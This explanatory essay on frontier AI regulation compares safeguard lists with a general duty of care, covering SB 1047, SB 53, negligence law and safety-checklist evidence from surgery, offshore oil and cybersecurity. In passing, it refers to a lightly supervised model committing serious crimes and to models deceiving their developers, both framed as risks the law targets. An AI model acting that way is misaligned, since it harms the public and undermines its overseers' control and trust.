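# Whether lists of required safeguards in frontier AI law lead to box-ticking or set a useful minimum

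## What is the dispute about, and how can a list relate to a wider duty?

Frontier AI law means the statutes and codes that govern the companies building the most capable AI models. California and the European Union have both adopted such law since 2024, and much of it consists of lists of measures a company must carry out or subjects its safety documents must cover. People who agree that governments should regulate these companies still disagree about what the lists achieve.

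California's 2025 statute SB 53 defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It also defines a class of large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). OpenAI and Anthropic are familiar examples of large frontier developers.

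A *safeguard list* names the measures a developer must carry out or the topics it must address. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, contained one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March 2024 version would have required a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities in a planned model to protect the model against unauthorized access, build in a way to shut it down fully and follow a written safety protocol, among other things.

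A *general duty* does not specify which measures to take. For example, California's Civil Code holds people responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. Lawyers more often call this standard reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances.

The debate involves three claims about safeguard lists. One is that they cause box-ticking, where a company meets the wording of each item without reducing the risk it is meant to address. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules for frontier AI can go out of date and "lead to a box-ticking attitude". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the same concern about SB 53's reporting duties, which companies might satisfy with data that improves nobody's understanding.

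Some companies argue that a developer that completes the list should be shielded from negligence lawsuits. They reason that if a firm did what the legislature specified, it should not have to face a jury that may expect something different.

Others see the list as a required minimum, with the general duty still in force beyond it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal agencies to be able to set standards that include "minimum safety measures" (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, also describes the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a minimum standard.

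These claims are compatible. Box-ticking describes how companies behave, while "shield" and "floor" describe what a list does in law. A legislature could write a good legal floor and every developer could still treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Much of the argument depends on the law of negligence, which lets an injured person recover money from someone whose carelessness caused the injury. The injured person must prove that the other side owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

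*United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, shows how the elements work and is the source of the best-known test of breach. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored in New York harbor with a cargo of flour. A tug's deckhand and a harbormaster readjusted her lines badly. She broke adrift with five other barges, struck a tanker whose propeller pierced her hull, and sank. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Her owner sued, and the court had to decide whether the owner's own carelessness should reduce the damages it recovered.

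The owner had a duty to look after the barge, and the court found that the bargee's unexcused absence during working hours breached that duty. His absence did not cause the breakaway or the collision, because nobody would have listened to his protests about the lines. But if he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called over two tugs with pumps, which could have kept the barge afloat. The owner could therefore recover all of the collision damage but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

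Judge Learned Hand wrote that "there is no general rule" about when a bargee may leave the barge, because the precautions an owner owes depend on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is a breach when B is less than P multiplied by L.

Suppose an AI developer could spend $2 million a year to monitor customer accounts for signs of hacking. Without monitoring, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a customer uses the model in a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. If monitoring would stop every such attack, it would avert $5 million of expected harm a year (P times L). That is more than monitoring costs, so under the formula a developer that goes without it is in breach. If monitoring would stop only a third of the attacks, it would avert about $1.7 million of expected harm,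 which is less than it costs, and the developer would not be in breach.

Nobody knows P for a frontier model this precisely, and courts seldom have numbers to multiply. Hand used the algebra only to bring the idea "into relief". But the test does show that a developer could complete every measure on a safeguard list and still omit an unlisted one that was worth its cost. Similarly, the court held that properly tying up the barge was "not in all cases a sufficient answer" to the bargee's absence.

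### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a duty of reasonable care a standard, as opposed to a rule. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court or regulator decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what someone did.

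Because of that timing, Kaplow argues, a rule takes more work to create than a standard but less to use. Lawmakers writing a rule must work out in advance what good conduct looks like. Under a standard, everyone subject to it has to predict what a court will require, and the court has to work out the answer again after the event. The more often the law applies, the more this work is repeated and the stronger the case for a rule. Kaplow also expected that people who can easily learn a rule's content will follow it more closely than a standard whose content is settled later.

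Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detailed testing rule costs $10 million more to write than a duty to test reasonably, and that the duty costs an extra $100,000 in advice and litigation per model release. The rule recovers its extra cost after 100 releases. A dozen developers with three major releases a year each would take almost three years to reach 100, and a testing rule written for this year's models may not stay useful that long.

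That is close to the reasoning of Schuett and colleagues, who use the term "principles" where Kaplow uses "standards". They recommend that frontier AI regulation start mostly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and become more rule-based over time. Their stated assumptions are that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, developers know more than regulators, and developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. They concede that someone who rejects those assumptions might reasonably want more rules at the outset.

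Real safeguard lists mix rules and standards, so the distinction between a list and a general duty is not the same as the distinction between rules and standards. For example, the March 2024 version of SB 1047 listed cybersecurity protections as a requirement, but used a standard to define them: "appropriate given the associated risks". A developer could not meet that requirement without exercising judgment, and a court could later disagree with the judgment. Kaplow also treated the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from when the law gets its content. The charge of box-ticking therefore has more force against an item that fixes the exact test to run than against one that calls for appropriate protection.

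### Four relations between a list and a duty

A legislature that has written a list must still decide what follows, legally, from completing it. There are four main possibilities.

The list can be a *ceiling*, in which case the law can demand nothing beyond the list from anyone on the matters it covers.

A list can set the conditions for a *safe harbor*, a rule that protects those who meet its conditions from some or all liability. The general duty still applies to developers who don't meet them. A complete safe harbor ends the claim against a developer that qualifies. A weaker version creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. The injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so this presumption may change little unless the statute also requires stronger proof.

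The list can serve as *evidence of care*. If the developer completed it, a judge or jury may count that in the developer's favor and decide how much weight to give it.

Or the list can be a *floor*. The developer must complete it and also take whatever further care the general duty requires. A legislature can set a floor and also treat completion as evidence of care.

The developer in the earlier example could have monitored accounts for $2 million. Its list requires it to test each model for help with biological weapons before release, restrict access to the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and keep a plan for responding to incidents. The developer does all three conscientiously but does no monitoring. A customer then uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. In this example, the court accepts that the developer owed the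 hospital a duty and that monitoring would have prevented the attack. The table compares this developer's outcome with that of a second developer, which replaces one listed measure with something that works better.

| Relation | Completes the list, omits worthwhile monitoring | Replaces a listed measure with a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The hospital loses, because the law demands nothing beyond the list | The developer violates the list |
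| Complete safe harbor | The hospital loses, although the general duty still binds developers outside the harbor | The developer loses its protection, but the hospital must still prove negligence |
| Rebuttable presumption | The hospital can win by proving that monitoring was worth its cost | There is no presumption, and ordinary negligence law applies |
| Evidence of care | The hospital can win, and the jury may weigh the completed list against it | The jury may weigh both the missing item and the substitute |
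| Floor | The hospital can win, because completing the list does not discharge the general duty | The developer violates the list, unless the law accepts equivalent measures |

The three measures are the same in every row, but the developer's reason to do more than the list requires changes. Under a floor, monitoring saves it $5 million a year in expected liability, provided that victims sue successfully and it can pay. Under a ceiling or a complete safe harbor, monitoring does not reduce its liability, so only conscience, reputation or customer demand can justify the $2 million cost. Anyone who claims that lists produce minimal compliance should therefore specify how the list relates to the wider duty.

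A law often relates its list to wider duties in different ways for different obligations. The March 2024 text of SB 1047 had a clause that added its duties to those in other law, as a floor does. SB 53 deems a developer compliant with its incident-reporting section if the developer follows a federal reporting scheme that the state has designated, which is a safe harbor for that one obligation. CSET reports that following the EU code brings a "presumption of conformity" with the EU's AI Act. As CSET explains it, the presumption governs how regulators judge compliance with the Act, which is separate from a lawsuit by someone a model has harmed.

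### Lists of actions and lists of topics

Participants in the dispute also tend to confuse two kinds of list. A list of actions requires the developer to do certain things, such as building a shutdown mechanism, while a list of topics requires it to describe how it handles certain matters but lets it decide how to handle them.

The main list in California's SB 53, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is a list of ten topics. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each of them, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The section does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the security must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that a company could comply by writing, in effect, that it does almost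 nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes what the statute provides as "disclosure of intentions".

The developer must also comply with the framework it has published, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If it has made a definite promise on a topic, the state can enforce that promise for as long as it stands. However, the developer chooses what to promise, and can later withdraw a promise by publishing the changed framework with a justification within 30 days.

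Other readers find a general duty of care in the statute that its text does not contain. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the statute's catastrophic-risk standard turns abstract debate into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". But the statute uses catastrophic risk to define what the framework and the reports must cover. Its closest approach to a general duty is an introductory finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and such a finding imposes no obligation.

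Each of the three claims changes depending on whether the law lists actions or topics. Box-ticking might mean installing a shutdown switch that nobody has tested under realistic conditions if the list is of actions, while for a list of topics it means writing ten thin paragraphs. A shield earned by completing a list of actions at least protects a developer that has done something about the risk, but a shield earned by covering a list of topics could protect one that has only published a document. However strictly the state enforces it, a list of topics sets a minimum for what the public learns and lets the developer decide the minimum level of safety.

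## Do lists lead to box-ticking in other safety fields?

Lists sometimes lead to box-ticking. Researchers who filmed operations at a Copenhagen hospital found that staff had recorded nearly twice as many safety checks as they had said aloud. Open-ended duties can lead to it too. The team behind the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft had to make its own argument that the plane was safe, but the official review of a fatal crash called the result a "tickbox" exercise.

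### How a list can weaken or improve safety

A list can draw effort towards whatever an inspector will check. Suppose the law requires a developer to run a biological-weapons test before each release but does not mention monitoring customer accounts. As an audit approaches, a manager moves three of the developer's ten safety engineers from monitoring to documenting the test. The test gets better, but the developer's models may do more harm overall if the engineers were preventing more harm by monitoring accounts than they do by working on the test.

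Items on a list also go out of date. A test of whether a model can answer exam questions about pathogens is less useful once models can help someone plan an experiment. If the law names the old test, the developer has to keep running it and may have no legal reason to run a new one.

Paperwork can replace judgment, because filling in a form is easier than working out what could go wrong, and a completed form looks much the same whether or not anyone thought about it. Inspectors face a similar temptation, because an inspector with a list of twelve items can finish the visit by confirming them, without asking about a problem that worries the staff but isn't on the list.

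On the other hand, lists stop tired or rushed staff from leaving out steps they know they should take. They are also quick to check. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a shutdown switch exists, while a court might need years to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. And lists bind firms that would do very little if they had to interpret a general duty. A rule that requires testing makes careless developers start testing, even if it changes nothing for those that already test thoroughly.

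To find out which effects are larger in practice, researchers need to know whether people carry out the items they report completing, whether doing so reduces harm, and whether they neglect something else as a result. Surgery has unusually good data on these questions.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and count the needles and sponges.

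*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, by comparing patients before and after each hospital adopted it. Deaths and complications fell sharply, and governments quickly acted on the results. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it across the province, and found almost no change in deaths or complications.

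| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 pilot hospitals in eight countries | 101 hospitals in Ontario |
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, for both | No, for either |

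Ontario's figures rule out a halving of deaths but not a smaller benefit. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

In an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, Lucian Leape blamed box-ticking. Hospitals had reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Leape thought the true figure was much lower, and that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used", according to extracts in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* He also noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had used a standard version unchanged, which he took as a sign that surgical teams had never worked out how to adapt it to their own practice.

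Leape could not confirm this because nobody was observing Ontario's operating rooms. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) checked the same suspicion in Copenhagen, using video and audio recordings of 45 gynecological operations from 2021. A nurse ticked off the hospital's 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. The computer records showed that staff completed 89% of the items on average, but the recordings showed 47%. The second stage, which had eight items, took a median of 42 seconds.

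This is very direct evidence of box-ticking, though the scoring was strict. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent check of a patient's allergies would not have counted. The study also covered only one operating room and was too small to show whether the missing checks harmed anyone.

Box-ticking may still not be the main reason for Ontario's result. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in the eight pilot hospitals after it, partly because the Ontario study included many more minor operations. The pilot hospitals in poorer countries also had more room to improve. Their death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%, while the rate in the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014),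 Urbach and colleagues replied to their critics that North American hospitals had required several of the listed steps for years. A list of steps that people already take is unlikely to save many lives, even if they follow it faithfully.

They also suspected that the early studies had overstated the benefit. A before-and-after comparison with no control group cannot separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes, and staff who know they are in a study may take more care. At one of the eight pilot hospitals, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety steps that Haynes and colleagues tracked. That figure stayed the same after the checklist was introduced, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork or extra care during the study could explain the fall. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the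 overall results, but the teams without an observer also knew about the study.

Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* reports that Atul Gawande, a co-author of the pilot study, objected that the Ontario study might have covered too few operations, cases that were too simple, and too short a period. The objection about size is weak because the study covered more than 200,000 operations, enough to reveal anything close to a halving of deaths. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

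Randomized trials have not settled whether checklists make surgery safer. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two of them. In a trial of 700 patients at an Indian hospital, fewer patients died when teams used the checklist, but the total complication rate did not change. In a trial of 4,475 operations in Norway, total complications fell. But the Norwegian researchers excluded the quarter of checklist operations in which staff had not complied. This could make the checklist look more effective than it is, because surgical teams are most likely to skip it in emergencies, when patients are already at higher risk.

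There is little sign that the checklist made surgeons neglect risks it didn't list. Of the 17 specific complications that Urbach and colleagues tracked, one became significantly less common and two became more common, each by about 4 patients in 10,000. The total complication rate did not rise, though it should have if attention had shifted harmfully from unlisted risks to listed ones.

A program in Michigan's intensive care units had a much larger effect, and how hospitals ran it may be part of the reason. Peter Pronovost's team used a checklist to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in 108 units. Colleagues watched whether clinicians followed the steps and could stop anyone who skipped one. A cart held all the necessary supplies, and every team received regular figures on its own infections, so it could see whether they were falling. The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per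 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months, though this was also a before-and-after comparison.

Ontario's surgeons could be sued for negligence the whole time, so completing the checklist was never all the law required of them. If Leape's diagnosis is right, this wider duty of care did not stop people from ticking boxes.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a system of written permits to prevent that kind of mistake, but staff often did not follow it.

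Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, also criticized the law. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported his view that many safety regulations imposed solutions rather than objectives and had fallen behind the technology, and that official guidance tended to discourage alternatives. He saw a danger that compliance would take precedence over wider safety. Critics of the lists in frontier AI law make much the same complaint.

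Cullen recommended that each operator write a *safety case*, a document showing that its platform and its way of managing safety were adequate. The operator had to set out its objectives, how it would achieve them, the performance standard it had to meet, and how it would monitor its performance. The resulting regulations took effect on May 31, 1993, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

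Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against lists than it looks, because the government had also enforced the old rules badly. The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* describes how the Department of Energy was responsible both for getting oil out of the North Sea quickly and for keeping workers safe, and failed to monitor and inspect platforms properly. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* reports that an academic named Carson had written of "institutionally tolerated non-compliance" in the industry a decade before the disaster. If companies were breaking the rules and regulators let them, we can't learn much from the disaster about how well the rules would have worked if everyone had followed them.

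The reform is similarly hard to judge because the government also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE in 1991. Any later improvement in platform safety could be due as much to a more independent regulator as to the safety case.

Charles Woolfson, a critic of the reformed regime, argued that the industry dismissed any rule with a specific target as "old-fashioned" and used the language of goal-setting to win wide discretion. The discretion that lets a company depart from an outdated rule under a safety case also lets it do less than a good rule would have required. One industry figure told the inquiry that nobody could legislate safety into existence, but that there had to be enough law to maintain minimum standards. Cullen, the best-known critic of prescriptive offshore rules, broadly agreed.

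### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can become a box-ticking exercise too. On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

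Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". He thought a careful one would have identified the hazards in time to prevent the crash. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case shared this assumption, so the work became "a paperwork and ‘tickbox’ exercise", as quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that he also found problems in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases, including their "bureaucratic length".

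Because the review followed a crash, it can't show how often safety cases fail. It does show that people can still be tempted to produce paperwork after a fixed list is removed. Cullen himself later said that safety cases were "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010, but it did not go back to fixed rules. One of the four recommendations it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases". The new name would have reminded authors to look for danger rather than reassurance, though a new title alone would probably have made little difference.

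### Cybersecurity certificates

Cybersecurity resembles frontier AI more than surgery does, because attackers adapt to whatever defenses a company installs. It also has many lists of safeguards. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, certifies organizations that have five basic kinds of technical control, including firewalls, malware protection and prompt software updates. The government says organizations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

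That figure may largely reflect which organizations seek a certificate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 careful firms makes a claim each year, compared with 10 in 100 careless firms. If only the careful firms apply, certified firms will make 90% fewer claims than the rest even if the certificate changes nothing. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare similar firms, ideally some that were required to adopt the controls and some that were not.

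The payment card industry requires merchants to meet a long security standard. The retailer Target said it had been certified under that standard in September 2013. Within about three months, hackers had stolen some 40 million card numbers from it. Target had also bought software to detect malware, but staff did not act on its alerts in time. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a company has detection software far more easily than that its staff will respond to the alerts.

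One breach does not show that the standard is useless, since nobody can count the attacks it prevented at Target or elsewhere. The two examples suggest that basic controls probably stop many common attacks, and that a certificate is weak evidence that a company can withstand a determined attacker.

### Plans that firms write themselves

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) considers when a government should require plans instead of particular measures. A regulator can tell factories what equipment to install, which works well if the same equipment suits every factory. If it can measure the pollution they release, it can limit that instead. Where firms differ a lot and the harm is hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer argue that the regulator may do better to make each firm study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, which they call management-based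 regulation. Food safety law uses this approach when it requires processors to find the points where contamination could occur and decide how to control each one.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) examined laws in fourteen American states that required manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out. Using data on about 31,000 plants, Bennear found that those under planning laws cut their toxic releases more than plants elsewhere.

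So a duty to write a plan can change what firms do even when the law leaves the content to them. Managers who study the problem may find savings they had missed, since a plant that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it. A frontier developer has less reason to expect such savings, because monitoring user accounts for misuse costs money every year and much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Bennear's outcome data also came from the plants' own reports, so they are open to some of the same doubt as Ontario's compliance figures.

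The safety framework that SB 53 requires is a form of management-based regulation. It fits Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for using this approach quite well, because developers' systems differ and a regulator cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. But their argument assumes someone can judge whether a plan is good, and a regulator who cannot measure the risk will find that difficult too.

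### How specific should frontier AI rules be?

Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles, and they treat specificity as a matter of degree. A law could say only that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, or it could require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. For each requirement, they ask how much detail it should have at most and who should specify it. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including capability testing, weight security, misuse monitoring and controls on training data.

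The risk of box-ticking can differ between safeguards in the same law. Companies have decades of experience in restricting access to valuable files, so a legislature could write fairly detailed rules for protecting model weights. It knows much less about how to test whether a model would deceive its developers. A detailed rule for that would probably lock an immature test into law and encourage developers to get good at passing it.

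Starting with principles demands a lot of the regulator, so Schuett and colleagues also want regulators to gain expertise quickly. The offshore and Nimrod cases suggest how important that expertise is. In the offshore case, Woolfson complained that companies had turned goal-setting into discretion. The Nimrod team had an independent adviser and still produced a document that missed the main hazards. A legislature that adopts principles before it has a capable regulator could get the weaknesses of both approaches, with no definite minimum to enforce and nobody able to judge whether a developer has done enough.

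The finding that applies best to AI is that a firm's own record of compliance is poor evidence of what it did. Records and practice differed in Copenhagen because ticking a box took less effort than doing the check, and it likewise takes a developer less effort to report a safety test than to run one. Regulators can narrow this gap by checking the work itself, for instance by asking a developer to demonstrate its shutdown procedure or by having an outsider repeat a randomly chosen capability test.

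The success of particular checklist items carries over less well to AI. Before doctors put antibiotics on a checklist, they had good evidence that giving them at the right time prevents infections. Few proposed AI safeguards have comparable evidence, so legislators have less reason to think that full compliance would prevent a catastrophe. The case for a list is stronger for familiar failures, such as leaving model weights poorly protected or having nobody on call for incidents.

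AI regulators will also find it harder to learn whether a list is working. The Ontario researchers studied more than 200,000 operations and roughly 1,500 deaths, and still could not tell a modest benefit from none. Frontier developers together release only a few dozen major models a year, and the disasters these laws aim to prevent may never have happened. Regulators could instead count near misses, such as attempted thefts of weights or dangerous capabilities that a developer's tests failed to catch. But if a developer knows that a high count will bring an investigation, it has a reason to search less thoroughly.

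## How did SB 1047 place its list under a duty of reasonable care?

SB 1047 would have made its list of safeguards a minimum. Developers would have had to complete the list and also take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and a court judging their care could have considered the quality of their safety plans. The California Legislature passed the final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no court interpreted it.

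The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, along with expensively modified versions of them. It dealt only with "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a lightly supervised model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

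### What was on the list?

Section 22603 contained the list. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against unauthorized access and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety protocol. The shutdown had to reach every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to do nine things:

1. Specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care if it carried them out successfully.
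2. State its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.
3. Identify a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
4. Describe how the tests assessed the risks of modifying the model after training.
5. Describe how the tests dealt with the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models or create new ones dangerously.
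6. Describe how the developer would fulfill its obligations under the bill.
7. Describe how it intended to implement the safeguards in the section.
8. Describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown.
9. Describe how it could change the protocol.

The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026, the developer would have needed an independent audit each year. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

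Most of the fixed requirements concerned documents and deadlines. The safeguards left more to judgment, and the cybersecurity item's open-ended wording changed little from the March draft.

Several of the nine required items only named a topic, which a developer could have covered in a thin paragraph. But a protocol that described inadequate protections would not have met the first requirement. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi joked that a document in which Meta promised only to laugh at safety would fit the bill's definition of a safety protocol, but added that it would fail section 22603. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that a developer can comply with SB 53 by writing that it does almost nothing. That complaint would therefore have had much less force against SB 1047.

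### The duties beyond the list

The last requirement that applied before training, in paragraph (a)(8), was a catch-all that required the developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Paragraph (b)(3) added a similar duty to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" before release. A developer that had done everything the bill named could still have violated either paragraph by leaving out a precaution the bill did not name.

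Subdivision (c) went further and banned the release or commercial use of a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban depended on how dangerous the model was, no matter how careful the developer had been. Suppose a developer runs every test experts recommend and installs the best safeguards known, but still finds a 1 in 50 chance that its model will help someone kill thousands of people. The developer could not release the model if a court considered that risk unreasonable.

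The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". A supporters' guide, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, explained it as a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This doesn't help a developer decide whether a risk of 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000 is too high.

The annual statement would have made developers consider whether their protocols fell short of these wider duties. Under paragraph (f)(2)(B), they would have had to assess the risk that following their own protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harms. Even a developer that followed its protocol perfectly would have had to report that risk to the Attorney General.

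On paper, this is a sensible answer to box-ticking. An executive would have found it awkward to sign a statement identifying a serious gap and then do nothing, because the statement could become evidence in a lawsuit. But that possibility would also have given lawyers a reason to keep the statement bland. The annual audit covered the whole section, so the auditor might have noticed a bland assessment, but would have needed considerable expertise to know which risks were missing.

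Section 22608 kept the March draft's cumulative clause, which added the bill's duties to those under other law. Someone injured by a model could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim, and the developer could not have argued in defense that SB 1047 had replaced negligence law.

### How would a court have used the protocol?

Section 22606(b) told courts what to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken the reasonable care that section 22603 required. It named four considerations:

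- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of similarly powerful models
- the quality and rigor of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could still lose despite an excellent protocol, or win despite a poor one if it had been careful in other ways. The list was a floor, and the protocol was also evidence of care.

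The considerations put more weight on good work than on completed paperwork, so a developer whose protocol had all nine contents would have gained little if they were poor. The comparison with other developers would also have given each company a reason to keep up with its rivals. That incentive would have been weaker if every company's protocol were bad, but a court could then have relied on the other three considerations or on something else.

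Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which did not monitor customer accounts, had completed every specific item in section 22603, and a customer then used its model in a cyberattack on hospitals that did $500 million of damage.

The Attorney General could have sued under (b)(3), arguing that monitoring was an appropriate safeguard. The developer would have pointed to its detailed protocol and its record of following it. The Attorney General might have replied that rival developers monitored their customers' accounts, and that the developer had mentioned the danger of customers using the model for hacking in its own annual statement. Completing the list would not have ended the case, and either side could have won.

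The bill capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later ones. If training had cost $200 million, the first penalty could not have exceeded $20 million. With a 1 in 100 chance of an attack each year, the expected penalty would have been at most $200,000 a year, a tenth of the $2 million that monitoring would cost. The penalty alone would not have given this developer a financial reason to monitor accounts.

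The Attorney General could also seek monetary damages, and section 22608 left the hospitals free to sue for their own losses. If the developer expected to pay for all the damage, monitoring would again have been worth its cost. Most of the financial pressure to go beyond the list therefore came from compensation for harm, and developers might already have owed much of that compensation under ordinary negligence law.

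The four considerations applied only to the bill's own duty of reasonable care. They did not govern the hospitals' negligence claims, although a court could have used the same protocol as evidence in those cases. They also did not strictly apply to the ban in subdivision (c), which depended on unreasonable risk and did not mention reasonable care.

### How the wording changed

The list and the duty were related quite differently in the March 2024 version of the bill. A developer could avoid most of the safeguards by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or would come close to having, a hazardous capability. Later drafts called this the "limited duty exemption". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer that made the determination in good faith but was wrong would have counted as compliant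 if it promptly reported the error and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements.

Industry groups objected that a developer had to decide whether its model was safe before training it, but could not test the model until after training. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the bill only required a developer to determine whether it could conclude that the model was safe. If it couldn't, it could still train the model with the listed safeguards in place.

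By June the bill had left the Senate, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption. The committee agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist. It also thought the exemption contradicted the bill's premise that very large models are inherently risky. After this change, the bill required the full set of safeguards for every covered model, even one that turned out to be harmless.

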